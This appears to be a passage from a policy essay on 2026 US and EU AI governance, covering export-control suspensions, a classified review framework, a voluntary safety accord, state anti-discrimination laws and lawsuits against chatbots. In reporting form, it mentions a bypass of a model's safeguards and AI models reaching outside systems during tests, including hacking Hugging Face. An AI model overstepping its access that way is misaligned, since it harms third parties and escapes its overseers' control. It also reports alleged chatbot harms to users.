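On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban also applied inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer in order to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

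The government's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said it had seen the technique used to find a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government had published no case against the model to compare with the company's account. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records that the department ended the controls on June 30.

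OpenAI had a milder version of the same experience. In late June, at the government's request, it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, and officials approved access case by case, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told Gao that the White House was in effect running a system of "soft compliance". On paper, she said, a company could decline to take part, but not once officials had decided that its model was a security risk.

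These events complicate the table's comparison of how far each policy compelled companies. Biden's reporting duty was mandatory, but it only made companies answer questions and never took a model off the market. Trump's review was voluntary, but a company thinking of refusing could look at what had happened to Anthropic. Under a published reporting rule, developers would at least have known in advance what officials could demand.

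### A framework that few people have read

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that officials met the order's August 1 deadline and confirmed two days later that the framework was complete, but they gave no details. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, writes that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but unpublished.

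On August 4 the White House discussed the review with representatives of more than ten companies. Gao reports that advisers told them it would not cover open-weight models for now. Nobody can withdraw these models after release. The exemption helps Meta and Nvidia, which had lobbied against early restrictions on open models. They argued that such models improve security because more defenders can use them.

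Five Democratic senators had already written to ask what standards officials used to evaluate AI models and why they had restricted Anthropic's. By September, a coalition from the left and right was asking for the framework itself. Stan (2026) argued for publication on commercial grounds in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, because large companies had seen the rules and most open-source developers had not. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

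The government could reasonably classify the benchmarks, because a published test would show attackers which abilities worry it, and developers might train their models to score below the threshold. Neither reason applies to the rules on how a company submits a model, who sees it and what happens if it does badly. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed ways to strengthen the order, arguing that people should not have to accept high-stakes AI on "institutional faith".

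### The "super intelligence" order and the accord

Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests, without anyone intending it. In the best-known case, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main concern in June had been criminals misusing AI, but these incidents were closer to loss of control.

On September 29 Trump signed two documents, one of them an executive order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The White House announced the change in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that letters, websites and policy documents must use the new term, but older rules, contracts and grants are exempt. Michael Kratsios,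 Trump's science adviser, had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress, and the legal meaning stays the same until Congress adopts one.

The new name, "superintelligence", makes it harder to distinguish present harms from catastrophic risk. Researchers had used the term for systems far more capable than people, the kind described in warnings of extinction. The order applies it to everything that federal law calls AI, including a simple program that scores benefit claims.

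The other document was an accord between Trump and six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should establish for frontier models:

- internal controls to monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to stop it from hacking systems in unintended ways
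- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

The accord covers more dangers than the June order, since it includes biology, chemistry and a model's own misbehavior, but it is weaker because the government does not check anything itself. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a start". Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

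Neither account of the accord includes bias among the dangers, although the companies' 2023 commitments listed it as something to test for. In The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), a second round of the same pledges, companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. No such federal regulations have come into force, so by that wording the promise to test for bias should still stand, though it was never enforceable.

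### Whether this was a return to 2023

Some people see the officials' actions as a return to oversight. Gao calls the review a marked change for an administration that had campaigned for deregulation, and Defense One reported that agencies would have to expand their oversight of advanced AI.

The administration denies any such return. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the June order as a continuation of Trump's break with Biden's policy, and the order praises him for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" of his predecessor. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance, at the September event, praised working with companies rather than regulating them.

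Some critics agree that it was not a return, and they regret that. Axios stressed that the order does not require companies to share anything about their latest models. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that reducing AI's harms requires "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers.

Those who see a return are right that the basic idea came back, that the government should know about a dangerous model before the public can use it. The rest of Biden's scheme did not come back, and Trump's version has no standing duty to report and covers fewer dangers. But Trump's officials have used other powers alongside it more aggressively than Biden's officials did. Hardly anyone on either side of this argument was discussing the civil rights half of the 2023 order.

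### Present harms in the states

Neither the June order nor the accord requires anyone to prevent discrimination, and the September order only changes a name. The main federal safeguards against biased AI were still in the 2025 memorandum on the government's own systems. Congress did not add to these safeguards. It was at an impasse over AI in late September, Duball reports, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of the House's own AI task force, whose report had included a chapter on civil rights.

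States have been more active, particularly on automated decisions and chatbots. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups in hiring and other job decisions. The law also bans using ZIP codes as a stand-in for those groups. A warehouse company whose software favored applicants living nearby could therefore violate the law even if it never meant to exclude anyone. This standard is close to the disparate-impact doctrine that Trump had told federal agencies to stop enforcing.

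A Texas law that took effect the same day set the opposite rule. It prohibits developing or using AI with the *intent* to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove intent. So the same hiring software might be illegal in Chicago and lawful in Houston.

California's privacy regulator has written rules for businesses that restore some of what the federal memorandum dropped for agencies. From January 2027, larger businesses that use software to make important decisions about jobs, housing, loans or health care will have to tell people beforehand, explain the software's logic on request and, in many cases, let them opt out. The rules apply only where software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment, so a landlord who looks briefly at each score before rejecting a tenant may argue that they don't apply to him, much as a federal agency could argue over the term "principal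 basis".

### Children, chatbots and the courts

Protecting children has had more support across parties than preventing discrimination. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws said he wanted Congress to override the states, but not on child safety. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. In May, the Take It Down Act's 48-hour removal rule for intimate images took effect nationwide.

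On October 14, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

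In 2023 the argument about present harms mostly concerned crude or specialized software, such as risk scores and face matching, which a focus on frontier models left out. The attorneys general are now suing over a frontier developer's main product. The federal review would not help, because the NSA's benchmark measures whether a model can break into a network, not how it answers a suicidal teenager.

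Lawsuits can address harms that legislators did not foresee, but only after the injury, and the injured user must show that the chatbot contributed to it. Anthropic warned investors in September of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" about its chatbots, partly because it is unclear which laws apply. Courts may end up dealing with frontier risks too. In California, OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack, and the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying the models acted on their own.

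### Europe's ban and Europe's delay

A European Union ban on AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, began to apply on December 2, 2026. The European Commission announced it that month in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Unlike the Take It Down Act, it also targets the tools that make the images.

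The amendment that added the ban also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review (July 2026) explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets credit or public benefits, and their developers will have to check their data for bias. Most of the duties were due to apply in August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products will apply from August 2028. Until the duties apply, Europeans wrongly rejected by hiring software have to rely on older discrimination and data protection law.
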